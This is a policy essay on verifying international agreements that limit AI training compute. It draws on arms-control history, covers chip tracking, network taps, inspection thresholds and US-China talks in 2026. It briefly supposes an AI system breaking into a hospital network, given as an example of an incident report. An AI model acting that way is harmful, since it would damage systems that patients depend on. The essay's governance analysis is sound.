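There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state can safely allow. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles or which defences are weak, and beyond some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the monitoring one side can safely allow is enough to satisfy the other.

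Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, while also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Iraq no longer had banned weapons by 2003, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding them, and the United States invaded that year.

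Between the world wars, Britain wanted to keep its military shortages secret. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. France would not limit armies and air forces without inspections, and the powers never agreed to limit either. They could limit large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction.

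In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Its negotiators then devised a narrower scheme in which a sensor at one Soviet factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides judged this safe enough and signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

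These cases show convincingly that governments worried about exposure. It is harder to show that the worry decided the outcome, because other things changed too, including the Soviet leadership. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how often fear of exposure prevented a deal. Vaynman has also given two explanations for why the SALT talks succeeded after the 1964 missile freeze failed. With Coe, she credits better satellites, and with Volpe, she credits missiles that had become easier to tell from space rockets.

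The model also fits AI imperfectly because it treats arming as a pure cost, so an agreement always saves something. Training a large AI model can also bring in revenue, so a limit might cost both sides more than it saved. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a limit on military ones but would have deprived their economies of cars and lorries. The model does not cover bans that include civilian uses, such as a cap on all large training runs.

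### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban show how negotiators weigh detecting violations against opening their own countries to inspectors. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

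Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose different sites at random, three visits would give them about a 50% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would give them 81%. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 6% and 14%. Real inspectors would have started with the most suspicious tremors, but the governments could not have calculated how many visits were enough. Each extra visit improved the odds of detection but also gave foreign inspectors another opportunity to spy.

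War on the Rocks describes both numbers, three and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Disagreements about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording were also obstacles. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

### What each check gives away

The checks proposed for AI differ greatly in what a rival could learn from them.

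| Check | About military capacity | About trade secrets | Needs the host's permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pass | Where large sites are and roughly how big | How fast a company is building | No |
| Chip count | How much computing the state could mobilise | Which company has which chips | Yes |
| Location signal | Which region the chips are in, or which building if the signal is precise | Little | Yes, unless the maker builds it in |
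| Network tap | How busy a site is, and when | Questions, answers and data, if anyone can read the traffic | Yes |
| Re-run workload | What a military model does, if the rules cover it | The model, code and data, if the trusted machine leaks | Yes |

Checking by satellite exposes little more to rivals, because they already photograph the sites. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a limit that satellites can check needs no inspectors, so the host state does not have to weigh transparency against security. Limits on large warships and missile silos had the same advantage.

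War on the Rocks warns that chip counts could reveal how reliable a country's computing is, through patterns of chip availability and failure. A register of every site's address and contents would also help an air force choose targets. Governments have reason to take that risk seriously, because drones have already struck Amazon facilities. A location signal accurate only to within 1,000 km reveals much less, but it is also less useful to an inspector.

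Network taps and recomputation come closest to a company's most valuable secrets. Cankaya's design would show inspectors only hashes and a verdict, so the main risk is a leak from the trusted machines that re-run the work. If those machines are secure, inspectors could learn less about trade secrets from a re-run workload than from walking through the building.

How much a visit reveals also depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and few other secrets are nearby. AI data centres only partly fit this description because one cluster may serve shoppers, scientists and an intelligence agency. A government could move its secret work into separate buildings before opening the commercial ones, but the agreement would then need a rule for the secret buildings.

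According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 Iran deal comprehensively monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives needed for a bomb. They defend the omission, arguing that easy access to the bases would have helped the United States choose targets, and they think imperfect monitoring may have been enough. An AI agreement could similarly open commercial data centres to inspection and exempt military ones, but this is safe only if the exempt sites are too small for a state to break the agreement using them alone.

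### Separating the answer from the secrets

The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks proposes that monitoring systems be "filterable". The system itself would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than relying on inspectors to ignore the secrets they come across. The inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. The INF factory sensor followed a similar principle. The article concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of AI computing could achieve this against a hostile state.

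The article tests the idea with a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would not cap AI. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrow records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each country would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other was doing.

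The article's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis software helps inspectors find a forbidden training run, but it also helps them work out things the agreement does not cover. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power use, satellite images, job advertisements and publications, the reports might reveal when its next model is due. Inspectors can also keep the data and analyse it years later with better software. A state therefore has to consider both what a rival can learn from a report today and what it may eventually learn.

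This concern is well founded for detailed records but less so for bare verdicts. If each of 1,000 clusters reported "compliant" or "not compliant" every day, the reports would total 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes. If every answer was "compliant", a rival could learn almost nothing from them, even with excellent software. Most of the exposure comes from the accompanying details, such as when a run began and how many chips it used. Reporting on fixed dates could hide some of these, but an agreement meant to give warning has to reveal large training runs, which a laboratory may want to keep secret.

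Because filtering limits what inspectors see, it also leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Granting that access would expose the information the filter was meant to protect.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes several kinds of evidence so that an agreement does not depend on one. The paper covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that declared work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere. The six layers are:

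1. Security features built into AI chips, which could keep records of what the chips do.
2. Network taps that copy the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical signals such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes for staff.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. Built-in chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they require trust in the chip's supplier, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Taps and sensors could work with existing chips. The last three layers need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

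Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. Taps and sensors both need a secure computer to analyse their results, so a flaw in that computer's design could defeat both. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed now would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering.

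Governments would also have to accept different things for each layer. Intelligence needs no consent, but its findings are hard to share and hard for others to confirm. A security service could see a whistleblower programme as a rival state paying the country's own citizens to give up secrets. The paper proposes that whistleblower reports be narrow in scope and not made public. It also suggests that several parties approve any penalty, because a device that can switch off a rival's chips would be dangerous if one government controlled it.

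### What the proposed agreements would check

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed tend to use familiar tools. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which states have never used under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five protect whistleblowers. Only three would re-run declared work, although that is one of the few ways to confirm what a cluster computed. Four include kill switches, which can disable chips remotely and so go well beyond verification.

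Only four of the proposals set thresholds. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their speed limits into numbers of H100s, assuming each performs about 10^15 operations a second.

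| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans clusters above | Monitors or licenses runs above | Monitors or licenses clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | No figure | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100s |

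A lower threshold requires more intrusive access because a smaller cluster can cross it. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours. To finish in ten months, a developer would need about 100,000 H100s, which would be hard to miss in satellite images. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 1,000 H100s, and their cooling equipment could look like a hospital's. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 100, which would fit in a shipping container.

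The number of buildings to inspect grows too, because small data centres far outnumber large ones. A single new server can exceed MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Inspectors enforcing that threshold would need the right to enter universities, offices and military bases, where they would see much that is unrelated to AI. A chip register would reduce the number of visits but give a rival a much fuller picture of the country's computing.

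The threshold also determines whether a government can keep some sites closed to inspectors. An exempt military site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to break a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP, but only three days to break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's agreement therefore leaves almost no room for exemptions of the kind Iran received.

Even with high thresholds, verification would still require some access. A satellite can show that a cluster is large but not whether it is training a forbidden model. Aguirre and Miotti's caps on cluster size would help, because an oversized cluster would be a violation whatever it was computing. But xAI's Colossus began with 100,000 H100s, ten times Miotti's cap, so companies would have to shut down or break up some of their most valuable equipment. They would have to give up even more under MIRI's ban, since GPT-4 used about 20 times as much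 computing as the ban allows.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not publicly committed to any limit on computing power or any way to verify one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

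A separate session of the dialogue that month remains unconfirmed. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

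After meeting Xi, Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

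A promise about human involvement would be among the hardest to verify. It concerns how officers make decisions, perhaps in the middle of a war, and inspectors could not tell from satellite images or a chip register whether a commander weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it. Such a promise may still be useful as a shared norm, but it would give states little practice in the checks that a limit on computing would need.

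President Trump said in Shenzhen that AI needed careful watching, but he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. That opposition would be hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate that had access to American data centres. Some members of Congress want to go much further than the president. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

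Xi called for China and the United States to communicate more about AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American rule on remote access to chips. Beijing sees American checks on who uses chips as part of an effort to hold China back, so it would start out distrusting similar checks under a treaty.

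China has raised security objections to tracking as well. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's suspicion served its interest in promoting domestic chips, but it is not absurd, because a buyer cannot easily prove that a chip which reports its location does nothing else. An agreement could let both sides examine the device, whereas the Chip Security Act would impose tracking on foreign customers without giving them an equivalent right over American chips.

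The incident channel may be a modest test of whether the two governments can share sensitive information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well they protect sensitive information. This is the problem of transparency and security on a smaller scale. A report that an AI system broke into a hospital network could help the other side prevent a similar accident, but could also reveal what the system can do.

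Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that U.S.-China relations can support much more. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

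### Which comes first, trust or verification?

The sceptical view, set out in War on the Rocks, is that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. If a small lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to give warning or accept limits, however good the monitoring was. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise asks first why adversaries would negotiate at all, and then how to enforce a deal.

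NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further, doubting that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. It also argues that Washington often avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. This second point is serious for any verification scheme, because detecting a secret cluster achieves little if the government that finds it would rather not act.

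Baker and colleagues start from the possibility that two governments both want to slow down but refuse because neither can tell whether the other has. In Coe and Vaynman's model, which supports this view, good enough monitoring can make an agreement possible between states that do not trust each other. The INF talks are the best historical example, although Soviet leaders also had to decide that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

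The 1963 test ban talks offer some support for both views. Washington and Moscow wanted restraint enough to sign a treaty, and better seismometers could not have created that desire. But the difficulty of verification helped determine which tests they banned. American and Chinese leaders do not yet appear to want limits on AI computing, so better monitoring alone is unlikely to produce an agreement soon.

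That could change quickly after a disaster or a near miss. Baker and colleagues point to the international cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks. They want government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military research agency, to fund verification research now. They also call for trials with willing companies and for skilled attackers to try to defeat the equipment.

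Research of this kind does not require a treaty, and much of it could use a company's own chips without exposing anything to a rival. It is also slow. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fitting secure processors to existing chips would take two or three years. If governments wait for a crisis before starting, they could want an agreement long before they have the equipment to verify it.
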